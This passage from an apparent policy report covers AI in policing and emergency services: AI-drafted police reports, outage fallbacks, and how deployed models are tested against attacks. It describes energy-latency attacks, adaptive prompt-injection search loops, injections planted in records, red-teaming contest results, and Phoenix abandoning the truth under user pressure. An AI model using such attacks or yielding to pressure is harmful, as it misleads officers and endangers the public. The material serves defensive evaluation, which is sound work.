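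For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report. Suppliers may not sell or share the agency's information, but they may use it to fix faults and improve accuracy. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, presumably so that lawyers can't treat the software's mistakes as the officer's own words.

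EFF supported the bill and pointed out that California police using Draft One, as it then worked, would have violated it. The law doesn't require agencies to keep the edit history or the officer's notes. The audit trail must identify the footage used, but the section doesn't require agencies to preserve that footage. An earlier version of the audit-trail rule, described in a California Assembly analysis, covered interim reports as well as first drafts and final reports.

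The law also defines AI narrowly, as tools that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some officers use publicly available AI tools on their own initiative. Typing rough notes into an ordinary chatbot might fall outside the definition, and the agency would probably have no log of it.

Public defenders proposed California's SB 524. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, who heads their association, argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth". The sheriffs' offices in Riverside and San Bernardino counties opposed the bill. Legislative staff expected it to cost each agency little, but perhaps more than $150,000 in total across about 600 agencies, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025).

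### What agencies say in defence

Police departments that use AI to draft reports mostly cite a shortage of officers as their reason. Axon claims that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to the Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and some suppliers claim savings of 80% or 90%. But Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, cite studies in which the tools saved no time and introduced errors even when officers reviewed the drafts. Careful review takes time, so an agency may not get both accuracy and speed.

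Heber City kept using AI after the frog incident but added more review. A sergeant told a local television station that the department had learned from the incident how important it is to correct the drafts. Extra review is a sensible response to an obvious error, but it is less likely to catch a plausible one.

Some prosecutors are wary of police reports written with AI. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative that AI helped to produce. In Michigan, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in the state using the tools. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use.

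In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a company selling both report-writing software and other police equipment has a reason to keep awkward details about its equipment out of reports. Axon, for example, sells report-writing software and Taser stun guns. A supplier could build such a bias into a model before signing it, and the signature would still be valid. If agencies kept the first drafts and the footage, researchers could count how often the drafts failed to mention a stun gun that an officer fired on camera.

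## Keeping the service running during an attack

An attacker who can't make a model give a wrong answer may still be able to stop it from answering. Emergency services have coped with broken phones and frozen computers for decades, usually by going back to paper and radio. AI makes outages harder to handle because it adds components that can fail. It also takes over the work that staff would have to do by hand during an outage, so they get less practice at it.

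If the city in the earlier example loses its translation software, the Spanish-speaking caller has to wait for an interpreter. A call-taker who has relied on automatic summaries for two years has to type one while listening. No published study appears to have measured how quickly dispatchers lose manual skills once AI takes over a task. The agency may also have too few people to handle the extra work. If Phoenix's automated line keeps 17% of the city's 605,000 yearly non-emergency calls away from operators, its failure would send operators about 280 extra calls a day.

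### How outages add up

Suppose a call passes through a phone system, dispatch software and an AI model, each available 99.9% of the time. If the service needs all three and they fail independently, its availability is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

A year has 8,760 hours, so the service is down for about 26 of them. With only the phones and the dispatch software, it would be down for about 17.5. The model causes the extra downtime only if work stops when the model fails. If call-takers can carry on without a transcript, the model's failures slow them down but don't count as outages.

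Now add a fallback that works 99% of the time. The service fails completely only when the fallback is also down, which reduces 26 hours to 1% of that, or about 16 minutes. This assumes that the two fail independently. If a share *c* of outages also disables the fallback, the yearly total in hours is

26 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.01]

When *c* is 10%, the total is almost three hours, about 11 times as long as with an independent fallback. If one attack always disables both, the fallback doesn't help and the total is 26 hours again. An agency therefore gains more by removing shared weaknesses than by making the fallback slightly more reliable.

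Like a camera's accuracy on ordinary images, these availability figures are averages. An attacker can choose the night of a wildfire.

### Floods of calls

A call centre can answer only as many calls at once as it has call-takers. In August 2026, Colorado Springs police arrested a man accused of calling 911 more than 280 times, according to *Colo. Man Accused of Calling 911 Nearly 300 Times Arrested After Standoff* (2026). If each call took a minute, the calls would have occupied one call-taker for more than four and a half hours in total. That would be a much more serious problem for a centre with two people on the night shift than for a large one.

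Call-takers soon recognise one persistent caller, but a flood of calls from hundreds of faked numbers is harder to handle because any call might be real. Synthetic voices would let one person keep many of these conversations going at once.

An automated line can answer far more calls at once, but the number of operators still limits how many callers can speak to a person. In Phoenix, fake callers could all ask for a person and still reach the operators. An agency can reserve some operators for 911 so that a flood on the non-emergency line can't occupy everyone. It can also have neighbouring centres take its overflow, although that will include fake calls as well as real ones.

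### Inputs that use up computing time

Energy-latency attacks can overload a model with very few requests. As Gu, Gao and colleagues explain in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the inputs look ordinary and often pass rate and size limits, the usual defence against floods of requests. The model may still answer correctly, so a monitor that checks only the answers can miss the attack.

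Attackers often try to slow speech recognisers and language models with inputs that delay the end marker, so that the model keeps generating text. In one study that Gu and colleagues cite, small changes to a recording made speech recognition take up to 40 times as long. In another, changing a single character or token made translation software take up to 32 times as long.

Models that reason before answering are more exposed to attacks that lengthen their output. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes an attack that searches for short prompts that produce long outputs, without access to the model's internals. Gu and colleagues report that it used 50 to 100 times as many tokens as a standard request. Another attack, OverThink, hides decoy puzzles in public text that a model will read while answering someone else's question. The model then used up to 46 times as many tokens on reasoning and still answered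 the original question correctly. A false witness could put such a puzzle in an online statement. Restricting the model's tools would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't use any.

A slower model doesn't necessarily mean a slower service. If one step normally takes a share *f* of the total time *T*, and an attack makes that step *A* times slower, the new total is

T × [1 + f × (A − 1)]

Suppose a call summary normally takes 8 seconds, including 2 for speech recognition, and officers need it within 20. A fivefold slowdown in speech recognition raises the total to 16 seconds, which still meets the deadline. A fortyfold slowdown raises it to 86. The summary is late if speech recognition takes more than seven times as long as normal.

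The most direct defence is to cap the work the model may do for each request, such as by setting a maximum number of tokens. This doesn't require deciding whether the input is an attack, but the cap has to apply before the step that takes the most computation. For example, many object detectors propose a large number of overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. Limiting how many objects the detector reports doesn't reduce the comparisons, because it has already made them.

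Caps also affect legitimate users. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which small devices handle easy images and send those with uncertain results to a larger model in the cloud. An attack that made the results uncertain for nearly every image overloaded the cloud. A cap on the total number of images accepted from unknown users cut the slowest response times for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds. But the system also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown users, up from 2.8%. Nearly everyone who calls 911 is an unknown user, so an emergency service has to send requests above the cap to a person or a simpler program instead of rejecting them.

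None of the defences in the survey has been shown to withstand an adaptive attacker. But there appears to be no public report of such an attack on an emergency service, and the speech-recognition result doesn't show that the altered sound would survive a phone call. A cap and a timer are easy enough to add that they are worth having anyway.

### CodeRED

The best-documented attacks on availability target ordinary software. One example is the attack on CodeRED, a service that American cities and counties used to send residents emergency warnings by phone and text. Public accounts of the attack mention no AI model. CodeRED's customers lost access on 10 November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the INC Ransom gang later said it had entered the supplier's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on the 10th, after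 ransom talks failed. Local governments in 15 states issued notices to residents.

The agencies should have been able to fall back on the federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which sends warnings to mobile phones and broadcasters. But its managers disconnected authorities that used CodeRED to send IPAWS alerts, as a precaution, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). The managers could no longer trust messages from CodeRED's customers, so some agencies lost both systems without the attackers needing to break into IPAWS.

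In Minnesota, Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) directed residents to the county website and official Facebook pages. These can inform people who are already looking for news, but they are unlikely to wake anyone during a night-time evacuation. On 16 December, 36 days after CodeRED's customers lost access, Weld County, Colorado, announced that it could send alerts again (*Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents*, 2025).

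The supplier had built a replacement in a clean environment, but its backup dated from 31 March, more than seven months before the attack, and some user accounts were missing. A resident who had signed up in the summer might have assumed they would still get warnings.

Customers also had to act without knowing what had happened. Three days after the gang says it encrypted the files, Fort Worth had heard only that the supplier had suspended access over "potential security vulnerabilities". An agency that waits for an explanation before switching to its fallback may wait for days.

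### Attacks and failures at dispatch centres

At about 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026, malicious software infected the network of Suisun City, California, and affected 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and records. The city shut down its whole network. Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026) show that its dispatchers were still working from the Solano County dispatch centre on 22 September, 46 days later. Police and firefighters kept responding. Officials had not identified the software as ransomware, and the city's updates mention no AI.

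The fallback worked because it used another organisation's building and equipment. Alma Hernandez of Suisun City told KQED that the county centre took over the 911 calls while the city moved its dispatchers there. She also said the city had spent the previous year training for emergencies. A county centre can take over calls for one small city, but it might struggle if the same attack hit five cities at once.

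Vermont's outage was much larger. Nearly all of the state's police agencies and many of its fire and ambulance services use Valcour, a system for dispatch and records. Late on 16 November 2026, Valcour's supplier warned the state of a possible security incident, and officials took the system offline the next morning. *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) reports that it was still down in early December. At 99.9% availability, sixteen days of downtime would take 44 years to accumulate.

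DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) reports that emergency calls were unaffected and that dispatchers in one county used paper, radio and phones. The police chief in Brattleboro told Solsaa that the outage didn't slow responses, but that officers arrived knowing less about the situation and the people involved, which can put them at greater risk. This is one chief's impression, and Vermont has published no response times to check it against. But it suggests that an agency could meet its response-time targets during an outage while its officers faced more danger.

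No report mentions AI. An assistant that drew on Valcour's records would have lost access to them too, even if its model still worked. Officials had not confirmed a break-in by mid-November, so suspicion alone may have caused the outage.

Systems can fail together without an attack. In October 2026, dispatchers in Oakland, California, saw their software freeze, and the centre lost its phone lines, internet and dispatch system at the same time. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) describes how the centre had to send calls elsewhere. A plan to use the phones when the software failed would not have worked that day.

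### Losing a cloud or model provider

Many agencies rent the computers that run their AI, and often the model too. Microsoft's services failed in November 2026, during a week when airlines, banks and the National Security Agency also had technical problems. Valley News' *A week of tech disruptions explained* (2026) reports that officials and companies said the failures did not appear to be connected, and adds that when many people depend on similar systems, one failure can affect them all.

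No public account seems to describe an emergency call centre losing an AI model because its provider failed. The effects would probably be similar to those of Vermont's outage but milder, since the phones and dispatch software might still work. A call also loses the model when the provider's content filter rejects its transcript, and the same fallback should handle that case.

An agency can keep a second model from another company on standby. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down for only about half a minute a year. But one outage could take down both if the two companies rent the same cloud or the agency reaches both models through one login service. The standby also needs the same security tests as the main model. If the standby is easier to fool with injected instructions, an attacker who knows this has a good reason to knock out the main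 model.

### Designing a fallback

Staff need to know when to switch, and they shouldn't have to diagnose the fault first. For the city in the example, the rules might look like this:

| What fails | When to switch | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | No translation after 10 seconds | Bring an interpreter onto the call |
| Call summary | No summary after 20 seconds | Type the address, the threat and any injuries |
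| Dispatch software | Frozen for a minute, or signs of an intruder | Use paper cards, radio and a printed list of units |
| Phones or the whole building | Test calls fail | Move calls, then dispatchers, to a neighbouring centre |
| Public alerts | The system rejects a test message, or the supplier suspends access | Use sirens, local radio and officers going door to door |

The times are only examples, but each rule depends on something that a dispatcher or a simple timer can observe. Some triggers can be automatic. Suisun City's network shuts down by itself when it detects an intruder, according to a city spokesman cited in TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). This can stop malicious software from spreading at dawn, when few technicians are awake. It also lets anyone who can set off the detector shut down the network.

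Gu and colleagues warn that a fallback can become a target. A hoax caller might prefer a control room that is working on paper, because staff can't look up earlier calls from the same number. The manual procedure should therefore keep the most important checks, including calling back and requiring a person's approval before armed officers go to a house.

Returning to the main system after an attack should take longer than switching to the backup. In Suisun City, technicians had to inspect every network function before restoring it. After an extortion attack in 2023, staff in Hayward, California, also had to check and restore each system separately, including computer-aided dispatch (City of Hayward's *Hayward municipal computer network restored following disruptive cybersecurity event* (2023)).

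After the CodeRED attack, CPO Magazine published advice that agencies prepare other channels, such as radio, sirens and pre-approved social media posts, and hold drills for the failure of the alert system. The list also included IPAWS, which many of those agencies had just lost. A drill that switched off CodeRED and everything connected to it might have shown them beforehand that they would lose IPAWS too.

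Drills are mainly useful for finding specific faults, such as an expired password or a new recruit who has never dispatched from a paper map. Switching off the AI tools for an hour on an ordinary shift would also show whether call-takers have become slower or less accurate at working without them. Drills can't easily prove that a fallback works 99% of the time, because an agency would need 299 flawless drills in a row to be 95% confident of that, which would take nearly six years at one a week.

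Backups need to be out of an intruder's reach, which usually means keeping at least one copy disconnected from the network. They also need to go back to before the break-in. If the gang really entered the CodeRED supplier's systems nine days before encrypting them, a week of backups would not have gone back far enough, and every copy might have contained whatever the intruders had installed. Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year would protect against this without losing seven months of sign-ups.

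An AI model is easier to back up than case records because its file rarely changes. A model the size of HTX's Phoenix, with 123 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, takes up about 246 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The agency also needs copies of everything else that determines how the model behaves, including its instructions, filters and tool permissions.

To restore the model, technicians first rebuild the computer from clean software, then load the model file and check its signature. If investigators suspect poisoning during training, which a signature can't reveal, the agency must return to a version from before the tampering. Technicians then run a fixed set of old calls through the model and compare the results with those from before the attack. They should reconnect case records last, after checking the changes made since the break-in, because an intruder may have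 planted instructions in the records.

### On-premises or cloud hosting

An agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it when the internet fails. It can decide when to shut the model down and restart it, without waiting for a supplier to explain what went wrong. It also avoids sharing computers with a cloud provider's other customers, where an attack aimed at one of them could slow the police too. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on the software that schedules requests for a shared model, which made users wait up to 280 times as long for the first word of an answer.

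Separating systems inside an agency's own network can also keep services running. Ransomware forced Fort Scott, Kansas, to shut its city hall and core network in 2026, but its public-safety systems were isolated and stayed online (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*).

Cloud hosting makes the most sense for small agencies. A city of 30,000 people, like Suisun City, can't afford round-the-clock security staff or a second data centre in another county. Suisun City's permit and records-request portals kept working after the attack because they didn't depend on the city's internal network. A cloud provider also has spare computers to handle a flood of requests, whereas an agency with four processors has to make callers wait. But the agency pays for the extra capacity it uses, so an attacker who makes each request take 50 times as much computation may exhaust the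 agency's budget instead of the processors.

The CodeRED break-in affected customers in many states, which shows the main drawback of a shared supplier. Most small agencies are probably better off renting the main system and keeping a basic fallback on site. The fallback could be a small speech-recognition model on a computer that has its own power supply and never connects to the main network, or just paper cards and a radio. A large agency that hosts its own model can rent its standby instead, as long as a stolen administrator password for one system doesn't also open the other.

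## How deployed models are tested and what the results leave out

Before anyone has attacked a model in service, an agency has little besides test results to go on when it decides how far to trust the model. Those results depend heavily on who did the attacking and how many tries they had, and published figures often leave out one or both. Testers have four main methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
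|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set: the same stored attacks for every model | Whether a new version is worse than the old one | Any attack that isn't on the list |
| Adaptive attack: a person or program revises each attempt after seeing the last result | How a defence holds up against someone who studies it | Attacks the tester didn't think of or couldn't afford |
| Open red-teaming: outsiders compete to break the system | Ideas the developer never had | How often anyone would attack in practice |
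| Field monitoring: staff examine logs of the live system | What happens in the agency's own set-up | Attacks that nobody notices |

An agency can rerun a fixed set of attacks after every update with little effort, but the set can stop showing differences between models. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting results on one well-known set of injection attacks because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished them.

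### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Tests on a fixed set of attacks can overstate how robust a defence is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

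The automated attacks all followed the same loop, in which a program wrote candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and wrote variations on the most promising ones. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of cases that both attacked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

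Two of the defences work by making the user's request more prominent than the untrusted text around it. On a standard test set, as few as 1% of the stored attacks got past them, compared with more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Four others were separate detectors that screen text for injections. The automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine workplace rules and didn't look hostile, which suggests that filters would struggle to catch similar attacks in police paperwork.

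Unlike a hoax caller, the attackers had a large computing budget and access to the detectors' confidence scores, which their search program used to measure how close each attempt had come. The study shows that the defences' near-zero scores were poor evidence of robustness, but because of these advantages it doesn't show that an ordinary caller could beat the defences. Nasr and colleagues hold that testers can do no more than try hard to break a defence and fail.

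### What later tests added

One response has been to enforce limits in ordinary software around the model, as CaMeL does, instead of relying on the model's judgement. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have tested these designs mostly on fixed sets of attacks too. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Stored attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one hand-written attack template, and they present the result as a single data point.

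*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But it is much easier for a program to detect a known secret in an answer than to detect that a summary gives the wrong colour for a truck.

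Model developers have had real success training their models to resist adaptive attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. When the models reasoned before answering, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Claude Opus 4.8, released about two months earlier. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell much less, from 23 to 13, so the improvement is smaller against an attacker who needs only one success.

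A police model that never changes can still become easier to attack as attackers get better tools, and an agency that retests only when it updates its model would miss this. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), models resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model became stronger. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences with excellent scores on fixed test sets let through up to half of adaptive attacks, though this was on only 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

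### Opening the test to strangers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of the public contests behind Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly steady rate throughout, so contestants were still finding attacks that worked when the contest ended.

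Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to a police force would have to guess both. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has since organised a three-week event with large prizes in which people attack agents as companies deploy them, with their safeguards. This matters to an agency buying a product because it will use the model and its safeguards together. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 alone, and none did with the company's strongest safeguards.

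A public contest that no attacker wins is also limited evidence that a system is secure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who gave prompt injection its name, commented in June on a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The 6,000 attempts were limited to what the participants thought to try. Only if they had been a random sample of all possible attacks would their failure imply that the true success rate was very likely below 0.05%.

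Public agencies have also run open tests, but on lower-stakes subjects. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three large exercises from late 2024. In one, 457 people signed up to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. Another covered office software, and the third, run with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. None involved a police or emergency system, unlike HTX's event at DEF CON. Given the turnout for the first exercise, a police force would probably have no trouble finding volunteers.

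### Phoenix's published results

HTX published test results for its Phoenix model in the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*. Prompt injection worked 6% of the time, and the model revealed its system prompt 8% of the time. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, so an attacker who sees it learns which rules to get around. Phoenix also refused 97.6% of harmful tasks involving images. HTX deserves some credit for releasing such figures, since Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models when VentureBeat compared the big developers in mid-2026.

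The report's appendix on safety tests defines each measure but gives no sample sizes. HTX adapted the injection test from Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates test scenarios automatically. In its own published runs, Anthropic used 100 conversations per behaviour, repeated everything three times and counted a failure when the judging model scored a conversation at least 7 out of 10. HTX doesn't state whether it did the same. If six of 100 attacks worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. If 6% of 1,000 attacks worked, the range would narrow to roughly 5% to 8%.

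Another AI model judged whether each injection had worked. The appendix describes it as a large frontier model but doesn't name it or report any check of its verdicts against human ones. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes and that attacks can fool them. If this judge recognised only half of the successful injections and raised no false alarms, the real success rate would be 12% rather than the reported 6%. The real rate would be below 6% if the judge mostly erred by counting failed injections as successes.

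The source of the attacks is also unclear. The appendix describes attempts to override the system prompt "under adversarial pressure", which sounds like a hostile user typing to the model. But Phoenix's users are Home Team staff, and outsiders can reach it mainly through the documents staff ask it to read. OpenAI's models have been much weaker against instructions in documents than against direct ones, so a single figure that doesn't separate the two is hard to apply to either.

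In the image test, HTX gave Phoenix pictures with harmful requests worded in five ways: a plain request, a claim of professional authority, emotional pressure, a realistic local setting, and a tentative or academic tone. Phoenix failed to refuse 2.4% of the requests. The test measures whether a user can get Phoenix to misuse a picture through the wording of a request, but not whether someone in the picture can cause errors with a patterned shirt or a written sign.

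A model that refused every request would have scored 100% on that test. HTX avoided this problem in another test by mixing questions Phoenix couldn't answer, such as those needing live data, with ordinary questions as a control. Phoenix declined 73.6% of the unanswerable questions. Its overall score of 0.869 is the average of that share and the share of ordinary questions it answered, which must therefore have been close to 100%. Nearly all of its errors were thus answers to questions it should have declined. HTX considers inventing an answer strictly worse than refusing in the settings where Phoenix will work.

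In two tests, Phoenix also abandoned the truth under pressure from a user or endorsed a user's fantasies 28.5% of the time on average. This can cause harm without an outside attacker. If an officer is sure that the pickup was blue, Phoenix may agree even if it wasn't.

The report describes no adaptive attacks, no altered images and no search for poisoned training data. One test asks Phoenix to recite Singapore's laws word for word, but it is a poor check for poisoning because the published score, 0.619, counts which words appear in both texts and ignores their order. Changing "may" to "must" in one section would hardly affect the score, though HTX warns that a small substitution can alter what a law means.

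There is also no test of whether Phoenix stays available under attack. HTX measured how many people it can serve at once, using 1,000-token requests and answers. The model accepts inputs about 130 times as long, and someone trying to overload it would send inputs of that length. HTX also found that after preference training Phoenix still had a 3.8% rate of "infinite generations", in which it kept writing without stopping. A cap on answer length would contain these, but an attacker who learned what triggers them could still tie up a good deal of computing power.

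### What 6% means when an attacker keeps trying

If each injection had an independent 6% chance of working on Phoenix, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. In 50 attempts, it would be about 95%.

These figures can be badly wrong, though, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose six attacks in every 100 always work on Phoenix and the other 94 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 20 times still has only a 6% chance of success, since every repeat gives the same result. The chance goes back up to about 71% if the attacker sends 20 different attacks picked at random.

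The target matters as much as the attack. Some tasks are hard to hijack whatever the attacker writes, and others are easy. Repeated attempts at a hard task mostly fail together, so the chance of a success grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older benchmark that show this:

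| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The result for ten attempts was close to the prediction, but the result for 100 was far below it. The gap was larger in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through the screen. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have produced at least one success in about nine scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario.

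Attackers can improve with repeated attempts, but only if they see the results. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to attack and risk discovery each time they try. This is especially true of Phoenix, which runs on an isolated network. An insider with an account can learn from every answer, but a stranger who plants instructions in 20 social media posts never finds out what Phoenix did with them.

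So 71% is neither a prediction nor an upper limit. A better estimate would require HTX to report how many separate scenarios it used and in how many of them at least one attack worked. Outsiders cannot tell from the overall 6% alone whether Phoenix has a small weakness in every task or a serious one in a few.

### Police tools without a published field score

HTX has also tested a "productivity co-pilot", an assistant that lets staff upload documents, sort them into official categories, ask questions about them and get summaries. Unlike Phoenix, it retrieves passages from those documents before answering. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy that HTX describes as an industry partner, ran the tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation published a case study.

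Knovel designed the test sensibly, using 100 documents for attacks, including trigger words and non-English text, and 150 for accuracy. It measured both the share of malicious documents that got past detection and the share of legitimate documents that the system wrongly blocked. An agency needs both figures for the same reason that *SentryBench* counts missed emergencies as well as successful attacks. The accuracy test was strict, counting a summary as correct only if it included every relevant fact, such as the date and place, and stated each one correctly.

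The case study contains no scores. Even if all 100 attack documents were malicious and none got through, the attacks' true success rate could still have been as high as 3%. The testers found that the models often drew their own conclusions from a text when they should have reported what it said, and that it was hard to separate a useful inference from an invention. HTX gives the example of a tip-off whose summary leaves out crucial context.

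British police use a tool with good published scores, but no one has measured how well it works in practice. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes the tool, KnifeHunter, which compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of 543 types. An officer uploads the photograph through a web page and receives an automatic report. Forces across the UK have used KnifeHunter, including in two rounds of a national campaign against knife crime.

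In laboratory tests, Mustafa and Husain mixed the catalogue with about 125,000 other images. KnifeHunter's mean average precision was 85.7% for moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% for hard ones, where 100% would mean that every picture of the right knife ranked above all the others. The hard photographs are probably the better guide to its accuracy in police use because many came from real investigations, but there were only 150. Records of KnifeHunter's use show that officers searched with it, but not how often it was right. An error could matter because the catalogue also notes whether each knife might be an offensive weapon under UK law, though a person confirms every match.

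The same researchers also tested several AI systems on body-camera video, in an experimental setup that no police force has used in its work. They gave the systems 27 public recordings, totalling 118 minutes, and checked whether each reported event had happened on camera. In the best system's output, 13.6% of events had no support in the recording, and 27.7% of spoken lines were attributed to the wrong person. All the systems did worse when the audio was noisy, and anyone near an officer can make noise. Here too an AI model assessed the output, but Mustafa and Husain compared its assessments with labels from people who had not seen them. HTX could add the same check to its Phoenix tests with little extra work.

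In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that no accepted method exists for testing general-purpose language models for police work, and they want forces to stop using them operationally until one does. A face-matching system has one task and a right answer, so testers can calculate an error rate that is informative for other police forces too. A general-purpose language model can attempt anything an officer can describe, and there is often no agreed standard for a good answer. For example, a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

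Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for summaries and assessments. It is weaker for many of the most important attacks, because the correct outcome is often clear. For example, a log can show whether an agent dispatched a car. A pause would also create a risk that is hard to control. Relins and Birks acknowledge that much of the current use comes from individual staff trying tools for themselves, and those people might carry on with a public chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose. But an agency that can't define a correct summary can't measure how often an attacker corrupts one, even with adaptive testing.

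### Attacks in the field

The well-documented attacks on emergency services have mostly targeted people, accounts and ordinary software. Hoax callers deceived call-takers, the Florida officer misused a valid login, and the gang behind the CodeRED outage encrypted the supplier's files. Nobody is known to have fooled a model with an altered image or a hidden instruction in any of these cases. However, these are only cases that happened to become public, not a survey of attacks.

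If known attacks on the models themselves are scarce, people may rarely attempt them, agencies may fail to notice them, or agencies may notice and keep quiet. The number that become public in a year is roughly

K = N × s × d × r

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed, *d* is the share of successes that somebody detects, and *r* is the share of those that the agency reveals. Suppose there are 500 attempts, of which 2% succeed, and agencies detect half of the successes and reveal a fifth of those. One case becomes public. Now suppose there are 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, but agencies detect only 5% of the successes and reveal a tenth of those. One case becomes public again, although there were 20 times as many successful attacks.

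*N* is probably small for cameras and phone lines, because wearing a balaclava or telling a convincing lie is easier than mounting a technical attack. It may also be small for language models that only write drafts, at least until agencies give them tools for dispatching units or searching records.

Attacks on language models that read documents are hard to detect. In most of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it. An officer who read only that answer would have seen nothing wrong. The agent's log of actions might have revealed the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect such long logs effectively. Even a visible effect could mislead investigators. If a prompt injection sent a patrol car to an empty house, the police would probably record the incident as a hoax.

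There is less reason to think that agencies conceal many successful attacks. The CodeRED, Suisun City and Vermont incidents became public quickly because residents lost alerts or dispatchers lost their screens. A falsified summary causes no outage, so an agency could conceal one more easily, but the agency would have to discover it first. Poor detection therefore seems a likelier explanation than secrecy for the lack of reported attacks on record-reading models, though there is not enough public evidence to distinguish either from a lack of attacks.

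An agency could estimate *d*, the share of injections its staff catch, by planting harmless test injections in its own live records without warning most of the staff. If they caught four out of 50, *d* would be about 8%, and a year with no detected injections would be very weak evidence that there had been none. The agency would need to mark the planted records so that none ended up in a real case.

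### Reasons for withholding results

HTX has not publicly explained why the Knovel scores are missing. The closest it comes is in the case study's list of risks, which includes disclosing internal methods that could expose "operational vulnerabilities if released publicly". An agency might reasonably worry that publishing a high attack success rate would invite attackers or breach a supplier's contract. It might also fear having to hand the results to defence lawyers. Axon gave a similar reason for not storing the first drafts of police reports.

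Secrecy is easiest to justify for the wording of an attack that still works. Nasr and colleagues considered withholding their methods but decided this would be more dangerous, because people would keep trusting defences that only appeared strong. However, they were exposing weaknesses in published research, while a police force has to protect a system that is already answering calls.

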